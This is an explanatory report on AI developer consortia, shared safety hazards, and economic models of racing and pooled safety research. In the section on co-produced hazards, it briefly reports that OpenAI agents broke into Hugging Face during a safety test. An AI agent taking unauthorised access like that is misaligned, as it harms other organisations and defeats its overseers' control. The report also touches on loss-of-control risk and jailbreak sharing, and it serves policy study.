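# How joint AI development affects the management of shared safety hazards

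## What AI consortia are and which hazards their members share

An AI consortium is a lasting arrangement in which separate organisations share information, testing, research or rules, or build an AI system together, without merging. The members are often rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example, compete for the same customers and researchers. All three are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They still have a reason to cooperate on safety, because some dangers of AI depend on what several developers do and no developer can remove them alone. Cooperation may help the members find such dangers sooner, warn one another and reduce them. It may also add dangers, since partners who build together have to make their work compatible and can come to rely on the same parts.

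### Forms of consortium

Consortia differ in depth, meaning how much of its work and decision-making each member opens to the others. In the shallowest form, members exchange information. In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, according to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF)'s *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The FMF is a non-profit body of large AI developers founded in 2023.

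Testing one another's models goes a step further, because rivals see the weaknesses of each other's models directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a study of how US competition law applies to such work, notes that the exercise was limited to models already released to the public.

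Members can also pool safety research. Through the Frontier Model Forum, they run an AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research on the risks of frontier models. The forum announced new grantees in December 2025, according to its *Updates*.

Members that adopt common standards begin to accept limits on how they work, and they may let an outside auditor check them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists joint documents on thresholds for safety frameworks (February 2025) and on security practices for AI agents (June 2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are planning a body modelled on the US financial industry's self-regulator. A standard that an auditor can check binds a company much more tightly than general principles do, such as the ten Dumfries House Principles that Anthropic,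 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, December 2026).

Some consortia build a system together. In March 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition with eight AI companies. One of them, Mistral AI, is developing a base model with NVIDIA, and the members are to contribute data, tests and expertise for its further training.

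The deepest form, a single project into which rivals merge their frontier work, remains a proposal. The nearest thing to it is a promise in OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead observes that the Charter leaves open which projects would qualify and what "close" means.

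How closely companies cooperate also depends on whether they deal with each other directly or through a body such as the FMF. In Felstead's view, an intermediary suits high-level principles, joint policy statements and some information sharing, while direct dealings allow binding commitments and hands-on exchange of expertise and equipment.

### Hazards that several parties produce

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and an accident is an event in which a hazard causes unintended harm. For example, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) might have permission to change a company's database but sometimes misread instructions. The hazard is the combination of access and unreliability. The risk depends on how often the agent misreads instructions and what the database holds. If the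 agent mistakenly deletes the customer records, that is an accident. If an outsider tricked it into deleting them, safety researchers would call it misuse, though the hazard would be much the same.

In formal models, "hazard" has a narrower meaning, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs. If that rate is a constant *h* per month, the probability of a catastrophe within *T* months is 1 − e^(−*hT*). For example, a monthly rate of 0.1% gives a probability of about 6% over five years.

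A hazard is shared, or co-produced, when its size depends on what several parties do. In the simplest case, any one developer's failure can harm everyone. For example, during an OpenAI safety test, a group of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source code repository run by another organisation, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a September 2026 report by 李 (Li Jia) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

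No developer can remove a hazard of this kind alone. Suppose, hypothetically, that five developers each add 0.1% per month to the chance of a catastrophe that would harm all of them and the public, and that their failures are independent. The combined risk is about 0.5% per month, or about 26% over five years. If one developer halves its own rate, at its own expense, the five-year risk falls to about 24%. If all five halve their rates, it falls to about 14%.

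An interface hazard, by contrast, arises where the work of two organisations meets, and each part may look safe to its maker. In the Nemotron Coalition, Mistral AI and NVIDIA build the base model, while LangChain contributes its experience with the software that lets agents use tools. Under a similar division of labour, the model's makers might test it only as a chatbot, while the maker of the agent software assumes that the model will refuse a destructive command. Each could find nothing wrong with its own part, yet the assembled agent could still carry out the command. Rivals who never combine their products cannot create this hazard between them, whereas each additional partner in a joint project adds places where one team may rely on a check that no other team has made.

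Many systems may also share one faulty part. NVIDIA intends the coalition's first model to underlie its Nemotron 4 family and to be open for developers worldwide to adapt. If poisoned training data planted a weakness in such a base model, products from dozens of companies could inherit it, and a customer who bought from two of them as a precaution would gain little. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same part. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in a hundred will both miss about one in ten thousand if they are independent, but they may both miss one in a hundred if they share the component that makes the error.

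Common safety tests can have the same effect as shared software, even though customers never see them. Felstead lists consistency among the benefits of standardised evaluations and adds that joint testing avoids the blind spots of individual developers. Both points are sound, but if every developer adopts the same test, they all share its blind spots. However, more people examine a shared part than a private one, and one correction can fix a fault for everyone, provided that the companies downstream install it.

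The effect of cooperation therefore depends on the hazard. An agreement to take more care would reduce the danger that one developer's failure poses to the others, but it would do little about a mismatch between a model and the agent software around it. An agreement to use the same base model would make common-cause failures more likely.

### Identifying, sharing and controlling

Managing a hazard requires identifying it, informing the people who can act on it, and reducing it or containing the harm. A consortium may do one of these tasks well and another badly. For instance, a rival's testers might discover a dangerous ability in a model and tell its developer, who then releases the model unchanged.

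Hazard identification covers testing a system before release and monitoring it in use. It includes near misses, which are events that could have done harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) classifies reporting systems partly by how far a risk has materialised, and treats near-miss reporting as a design choice. It draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries, which can show what options exist but do not measure what any would achieve in AI.

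The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the continuing exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from the formal report that a developer sends to an authority after a specified kind of event. The exchange is usually voluntary and runs in several directions, while the report is usually required by law and runs one way. The Forum warns that companies will tell one another less if whatever they say can trigger a duty to report. The warning is plausible, though the Forum's own members would bear that duty.

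After consortium members share information about a hazard, developers still have to act to control it. They can retrain a model, restrict who may use it, delay its release or shut down an agent that has gone wrong. The Forum notes that an organisation able to receive reports may still lack the staff and procedures to act on them. The number of reports that pass through a consortium is therefore a poor measure of safety. That number may rise because the hazards have grown, because members have become better at noticing them, or only because members have become more willing to report them.

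To show that a consortium does these tasks better than its members would alone, researchers need a comparison group, either developers of similar size and capability outside the consortium or the same developers before they joined. They also need a measured outcome for each task. For identification, this could be the number of serious flaws that testers find before release and that the developer's own tests missed. For sharing, it could be the number of days between the first discovery of a flaw and when other affected developers know of it. For control, researchers could count how often a known flaw reappears, or how many harmful incidents occur for a given amount of use.

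The third requirement is an account of who chose to join and why. The members of the FMF are among the largest technology and AI companies in the world. If their models proved safer than those of a small start-up, the cause might be their budgets, or a prior concern for safety that led them to join. New rules from outside also complicate the comparison. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If incidents fall in 2027, the cause may be the auditors' work rather than any consortium.

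By this measure, there is little public evidence on information sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 states that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols, and that this has supported their efforts to make their systems safer. This is evidence that members use the channel and that it works. But the update gives no count of flaws repaired, no figures from before the agreement and no comparison with other developers. Part of the reason is secrecy, since details of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, but the Forum could publish totals and delays without describing any flaw. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members. If those companies join at different dates, researchers could compare early entrants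 with later ones, which would help separate the effect of joining from the traits of the companies that join.

### The 2019 case for cooperation

The idea that AI safety is partly a problem of cooperation between companies is older than any of these arrangements. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gave an early and full statement of it, written when all three worked at OpenAI. The paper described active research collaboration between AI institutions as fairly limited at that time, when OpenAI was staging the release of GPT-2 for safety reasons. Although the paper is now dated, later writers still take its terms as their starting point.

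Customers, courts and regulators give most companies reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues argued that these reasons are weaker in AI, because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, developers themselves find safety hard to measure, and much of the harm may fall on third parties. Competition also rewards speed. The result can be a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all took care, but each believes it would gain by cutting corners. Cooperation here means maintaining an acceptable level of care while others do the same, and the companies can still compete in everything else.

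The paper sets this out as a game between two companies. Let *a* be the value to a company when both take care, *b* its value when it alone takes care, *c* its value when it alone cuts corners, and *d* its value when both cut corners. If the company believes that its rival will take care with probability *p*, it does better to take care itself when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 4. The company should then take care only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do so. If *b* is 2 instead, perhaps because a careful company that falls behind can still sell its product, a probability of one half is enough. But if *b* stays at 0 and the prize for getting ahead raises *c* to 12, the company should not take care even if it is certain that its rival will.

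The inequality yields the paper's five factors that make cooperation more likely: greater trust, larger gains from mutual care, smaller losses for a company that takes care alone, smaller gains for one that exploits a careful rival, and heavier losses when every company cuts corners. Askell and colleagues drew four strategies from these factors: correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks and about rivals' interests, collaborating on research and engineering problems, opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. They knew that self-regulation had a mixed record. Observers generally rated the US nuclear operators' institute above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, and they suggest that a government regulator able to impose penalties may explain the difference.

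The paper offers a theoretical model rather than measurements, and it acknowledges its simplifications. It assumes that being first gives a company at least a moderate advantage, which may not be true. It treats care as all or nothing, although companies can take more or less of it, and it assumes that each company can see what the other is doing. Modeling only one round of play probably makes its outlook too pessimistic, since companies that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. For joint development, a more important limitation is that the five factors concern only whether companies are willing to take care. Two partners who trust each other completely can still connect a model to agent software that was never tested with it.

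## Why rival developers take more shared risk than they would jointly

A developer that speeds up its research keeps the gains, which are earlier revenue and a better chance of leading the market, but the danger it adds also falls on its rivals and the public. The developer therefore leaves the part that falls on others, called the hazard externality, out of its decision. In 2019, Askell and colleagues described the resulting temptation for two companies that can either take care or cut corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets each developer choose any speed and assumes that a catastrophe at one developer ruins all of them. Its model shows how much faster rivals go than they would under a common limit on all developers.

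### How speed adds to the hazard

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer owns computing power that doubles every six months. It uses 5% for safety research, a share *x* for capability research (training stronger models), and the rest for serving customers. The developer chooses only *x*, which stays fixed for the whole period.

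Putting a larger share of computing power, *x*, into capability research ends the period sooner, but with diminishing returns. A developer that puts in 50% finishes in 18 months. One that puts in 25% needs about 22 months rather than twice as long, because quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace of research, and because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

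The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, and its danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accrues every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accrues with each gain in capability. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces both:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

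A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. The monthly hazards sum to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe during the period is 1 − e^(−*H*). At a research share of 50%, *H* is about 1.39 and the probability is 75%. Three quarters of *H* comes from the last three months, when the second half of the capability increase occurs.

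Slowing down therefore lets developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it exposes them to hazard for more months at each level. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*, which is the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If *V* is 1%, another month lowers *H* by 0.01. If safety research produced no knowledge, *V* would not be positive, because delay would only prolong the exposure, and even developers acting together would not slow down. With the numbers in the model, *V* is positive and rises with *x*, so a fast developer reduces more hazard by waiting a month than a slow one does.

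### The condition for one more month of delay

Suppose that *N* developers each train their own models and that each produces one *N*th of the total hazard. If they all survive the takeoff period, each owns a business of equal value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize, such as leadership of the market. Three more quantities matter:

- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the amount by which a payoff loses value when it arrives a month later.
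- *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers will own at the end, businesses and prize together. (It has nothing to do with the number 3.14.)
- *κ* measures how much the prize depends on speed. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^*κ*. If *κ* is zero, the prize is a lottery.

Under a common rule, all the developers arrive a month later together. Each loses *r* through discounting. Nobody's chance of the prize changes, because only differences in arrival dates affect it. The total hazard falls by the full *V*. The developers should therefore keep slowing down until

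*V* = *r*.

A developer that delays alone still loses *r*, but it changes only one of the *N* sources of hazard, so the total hazard falls by *V*/*N*. All *N* developers share that reduction equally, so the one that delayed receives only 1/*N* of the benefit. A developer therefore counts only 1/*N* of the hazard it adds.

It also loses ground in the contest. Among *N* equal rivals, a month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by *κ* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). The prize is worth *Nπ* times the developer's expected payoff, so the delay costs it *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of that payoff. It accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives the point at which racing developers stop slowing down:

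*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan calls the right-hand side of each condition a hurdle. The main scenario has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. With these values, a one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a developer's chance of the prize from 33% to 55%. A month's delay lowers the chance by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth one and a half times the developer's expected payoff, so the delay reduces that payoff by 2.5%. Discounting brings the loss to 2.75%. Since the developer gets a third of the benefit, a month's delay must cut the total hazard by 8.25% to be worthwhile.

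Under the common rule the hurdle is 0.25%, compared with 8.25% when the developers race, which is about 33 times higher. If one more month would cut the cumulative hazard by 5%, the three developers would take it if they decided together, but none would take it alone. Of the 8.25 percentage points in the racing hurdle, discounting accounts for 0.25, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

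The common rule maximises the combined value of the developers' businesses. It excludes the public's losses in a catastrophe and customers' gains from better AI. It is a standard for judging how well a consortium serves its members, and a government might well choose a different pace.

### Racing and coordinated outcomes

The gap between the hurdles produces large differences in speed and risk. The table shows Gan's results for several cases.

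| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
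| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The ideal common rule is close to a halt. Developers would put 0.06% of their computing power into capability research and wait more than four years longer than in the race. Few companies or governments would accept that, so the row with a limited delay is probably more useful. One extra year lowers the risk by 28 percentage points, but the risk remains near one half.

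Both parts of the hurdle grow with the number of developers, because each developer counts a smaller fraction of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle is 5.0% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. When there are four, they put all the computing power they don't use for safety research into capability research.

In this model, when three developers become two, the third one's computing power disappears, so the two-developer row does not literally show the effect of a merger. A merged company would own the chips of both its parents and might use them to go faster. The model also assumes that the total hazard at a given research share is the same for any number of developers. Gan tries the alternative, in which each additional developer brings its own fixed amount of hazard. The research share then need not rise as developers join, though total risk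 still rises at each step from one developer to five.

Most of what consortia do today does not change the racing hurdle. Developers that exchange reports of flaws may reduce the hazard, but *N*, *r*, *κ* and *π* stay the same, and in the model developers respond to a gain in safety partly by racing faster. An agreement to share profits would change the hurdle. If the three developers agreed to split half of the prize equally, whoever won it, *π* would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. With everything else unchanged, the research share would fall to 8.4% and the probability of catastrophe to 49%, which is about as much as the common rule with a year's delay achieves. Competition law might forbid such a profit-sharing deal.

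### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer that worries about the shared hazard could slow down alone and hope that others follow. In Gan's scenario, if one of the three developers drops to the coordinated share of 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three.

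Most of the improvement comes from the restrained developer nearly halting. Even if its rivals did not react, the probability would fall to about 61%. The rivals react weakly because they are still in a close race with each other. Each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, but this lowers its hurdle only from about 8.3% to 7.5%.

When one developer makes a milder cut alone, it achieves only a slightly larger share of the reduction that all three could achieve together. If one developer cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do, so acting alone achieves about 30% of the joint reduction. How rivals respond to a small cut depends on the size of the prize. In the three-developer case, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times one developer's business and speed up if it is worth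 less. The main scenario sets the prize at exactly three times, so a small cut by one developer has no effect on the others.

A voluntary promise by all three would not hold either. At the coordinated pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that each developer requires when it decides for itself. Each would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the others would keep theirs. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a developer gains more from exploiting a careful rival than from mutual care. Like their game, Gan's model has only one round of choices, so promises may be more likely to last than it predicts.

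### Where the numbers come from

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of real AI risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan assumed the discount rate and the size of the prize. Nobody has measured *κ*. Its value of 0.075 is the value at which racing developers choose a research share of 50%, and that share is also an assumption.

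The last point limits what the model can show about the contest. At a share of 50%, a month of delay is worth 8.3%, but discounting and the hazard externality together justify a hurdle of only 0.75%. The contest is the only other factor in the model that could explain why the developers go so fast, so its large part in the hurdle follows from the assumed speed.

The split between the two causes also depends on which one is removed first. If the prize no longer depended on speed, but each developer still counted only a third of the hazard it added, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. That would close 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule, so the contest would seem to be nearly the whole problem. If instead the contest continued, but each developer counted the full hazard from its own research, the hurdle would drop from 8.25% to 2.75% and the probability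 of catastrophe to 33%. That would close about 61% of the gap, leaving only 39% attributable to the contest.

The two answers differ because the causes multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every gain from speed, including the chance of the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. Because the causes overlap, a policy that fully removed either one would close more than half of the gap in this scenario.

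When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25% and refits the model, racing still carries a 25% risk, compared with 3.8% under the common rule. But the racing hurdle is then only about seven times the common one, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. The model cannot be fitted when the full-speed probability is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers past the assumed 50%. It also cannot be fitted when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The claim that rivals go too fast is therefore more robust than any estimate of how much too fast they go or any explanation of why. The claim still assumes that developers learn enough about safety during a delay to make up for the longer exposure.

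### Other models of the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. Gan's model fixes the safety share, whereas their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a given pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, which raises the risk. This setup is closer to a merger, because the industry's resources stay the same when the number of firms changes.

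Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firms keep racing although each expects the achievement to do more harm than good. In an account of the paper by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn of disaster and build the technology anyway. It also gives such leaders a reason to want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

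Giving each firm more resources always brings the arrival date forward, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. In a market with few firms, more resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend part of them on safety. A general restriction on computing power could therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

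The models differ on how rivals respond when one firm slows down. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one company can convincingly commit to developing AI more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one developer nearly stops, but only a little, and they may not respond to a small slowdown. Both models thus give some support to a developer that makes a large and credible commitment, but neither gives it reason to expect rivals to match that commitment.

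*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing, after which they keep earning from what they have built. The hazard depends only on the most advanced technology in existence, so a firm that lags behind doesn't reduce the danger by stopping. Gan's averaging rule instead credits each of three developers with a third of the total. Which assumption is better depends on the kind of accident. The leader matters most if the danger is that somebody crosses an unknown threshold first, but each additional developer adds risk if any of them could lose control of an already dangerous model.

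In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The high-risk case is a milder problem than Gan's, where each developer would break an agreement that all the others kept. Firms need only be confident that their rival will stop, and a consortium might be able to give them that confidence without penalties.

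Some remarks by company leaders fit this second description. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make and do not show what either company would do if its rivals actually stopped.

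Competition can also make products safer when a company's failures hurt its own business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Safer software lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others, so the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider may spend too little because it cannot charge for the full benefit of a safer model.

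In Gan's model, companies race faster because they want to take business from rivals, while in Tsoy's the same motive leads them to invest in safety. The results differ because the harm falls on different parties. Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, but not catastrophes. Companies may already have enough incentive to prevent ordinary errors, and an agreement among them could even weaken that incentive. The case for joint restraint is strongest where the harm spreads well beyond the company that caused it.

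### Experiments with people and language models

Economic models show what calculating companies would do, but real people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race online. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and 340 completed the study. Each played the head of a company against one other participant.

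In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Depending on the other player's choice, Unsafe earned 2.4 or 2 points, while Safe earned 1 or 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

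A player who chose Unsafe and went on to win or tie could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Even at 90%, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing everything, for an expected 99 points.

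Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Participants did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task before the race, did not predict their choices either. Players in a 10% version, which the researchers added later, seem to have chosen Unsafe more often than the others, judging by the test statistics, though a caption in the paper states the reverse.

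When the researchers looked for patterns they had not predicted, they found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with about twice the odds in the main regressions. The pattern was weaker in the type of regression they had planned beforehand, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance when the regression leaves out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated relation runs the other way, with those who were ahead slightly more inclined to choose Unsafe again. Fear of falling behind could plausibly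 explain part of the data, but the experiment does not establish that it is the main reason players chose Unsafe.

The experiment could not measure the effect of competition as a whole, because every participant had a rival. That would have required a version in which people developed the technology alone. The participants were also online volunteers, 44% of them from South Africa, who played for small stakes and did not answer to a board, a safety team or a regulator.

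In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with those of the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%.

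GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but it played differently from people. Pham and colleagues found eleven typical patterns of play, which covered about 87% of the sequences. The human participants showed all eleven, while most models kept to a few. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of the eleven. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both humans and Claude Sonnet 5, but it hardly mattered for GPT-5-nano. A researcher who used such models as stand-ins for company executives would get different results depending on the model.

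The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model to play a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

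Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five copies of a model, but the results neither support nor refute the economic models' prediction that more rivals mean more risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in these races, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%, so there was no steady rise. However, they ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and the payoffs in each round changed along with the number of players.

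More importantly for consortia, in both experiments a setback destroyed only the winnings of the player who had taken the risk. Unsafe choices therefore created no hazard externality, and the experiments concern only the other half of Gan's explanation, the contest for a prize. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they studied private rather than collective risk, and Pham and colleagues note that their game leaves out collective harm.

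A test of shared hazard would need a setback that wipes out both players' earnings, whoever caused it. Researchers could compare that game with the private version to see whether people take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. They could also let some pairs agree on a shared pace for both companies. The difference in risk between those pairs and the rest would be a first measurement of the gap that Gan calculates.

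## What pooling saves and how much of the saving becomes safety

Developers that pool their safety research can get the same results for less money, or better results for the same money. They may put the saving back into safety, spend it on something else, or treat the safer methods as a reason to develop faster. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how joint research changes what rival companies spend. More recently, researchers have modeled what competing AI developers do when safety becomes cheaper.

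### Where the savings come from

Every year thousands of companies enter research joint ventures, in which members share everything they learn. In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Sovinsky lists their benefits, including shared costs and risks, larger-scale research, complementary assets and easier financing. Sovinsky also warns that companies that work closely on research might later coordinate in the market.

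The simplest saving comes from avoiding duplicated work. If five AI developers each spend $10 million on a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they spend $50 million in total on much the same test. Together they could build it for $10 million plus the cost of coordinating. The saving is smaller if the five separate tests would have caught different flaws. Sharing also spreads fixed costs, such as a secure laboratory that costs the same whether one company uses it or five do. Developers can also combine skills, for instance when one is good at reading a model's internal activity and another at simulating cyberattacks.

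A group can also take into account spillovers, the share of one party's results that benefits others without payment. Suppose two labs each choose an amount of safety research, *s*. Lab *i* gains *b*(*s*ᵢ + *qs*ⱼ), where *b* is the value of a unit of research to a lab that can use it and *q* is the share of the other lab's research that spills over. Its research costs *s*ᵢ²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. A lab that decides alone adds research until the next unit would cost as much as the lab gains from it, at *s*ᵢ = *b*. Two labs that decide together also count the benefit *bq* that each unit brings to the other lab, so each does *b*(1 + *q*).

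If *b* is 10 and *q* is 0.6, each lab does 10 units alone and 16 jointly, and its net gain rises from 110 to 128. However, if one lab does 16 and the other goes back to 10, the lab doing 10 nets 146 and its partner only 92. The labs therefore need some way to hold each other to the agreed amount.

Cooperation can instead reduce safety research when the safer lab wins customers from its rival. Suppose buyers notice which model is safer, and each unit of lead in safety moves business worth *c* to the safer lab. Because a share *q* of any research reaches the rival, a unit of research produces a lead of only 1 − *q*. A lab that decides alone now does *b* + *c*(1 − *q*) units of research. The joint decision is still *b*(1 + *q*), since customers who switch between the labs add nothing to the total. With *c* at 10, each lab does 14 units alone, still fewer than the joint 16. With *c* at 20, each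 does 18 alone, so cooperation reduces safety research.

Labs do more research together than separately only if *q* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). This condition favours joint work on hazards that customers cannot see, such as a model's tendency to deceive its testers. For visible errors, competition may already be pushing each lab to do more than the group would choose, as it did with Tsoy's travel agencies.

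### When cooperating rivals do more research

The standard economic model of this problem comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two companies that sell the same product first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. One unit of research lowers a company's own production cost by one unit and its rival's by *q*. Each additional unit of research again costs more than the last.

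Let *G* be the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the initial cost of production, and let *k* be a constant that combines the cost of research with the slope of demand. Each company's research is then

deciding separately: *G*(2 − *q*) / [*k* − (2 − *q*)(1 + *q*)]

deciding jointly: *G*(1 + *q*) / [*k* − (1 + *q*)²].

The joint amount is larger when 1 + *q* exceeds 2 − *q*, that is, when the spillover *q* is above one half. A company's research helps its rival by cutting the rival's costs, and hurts it by making the company a stronger competitor. At *q* = 0.5 these effects cancel out. Above that, research helps the rival on balance, and companies that decide separately do too little because they ignore this help. Below it, research hurts the rival on balance, so companies that cooperate agree to do less of it.

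With *G* = 10, *k* = 9 and a spillover of 0.8, companies do 1.75 units of research separately and 3.13 jointly, an increase of 78%. With a spillover of 0.2, cooperation reduces research from 2.63 units to 1.59, or by 40%. When spillovers are high, cooperating companies also produce more, provided they still compete for customers. If they coordinate production as well, they do even more research but sell less than in any of the other arrangements. None of these arrangements produces as much research as would be best for companies and customers together.

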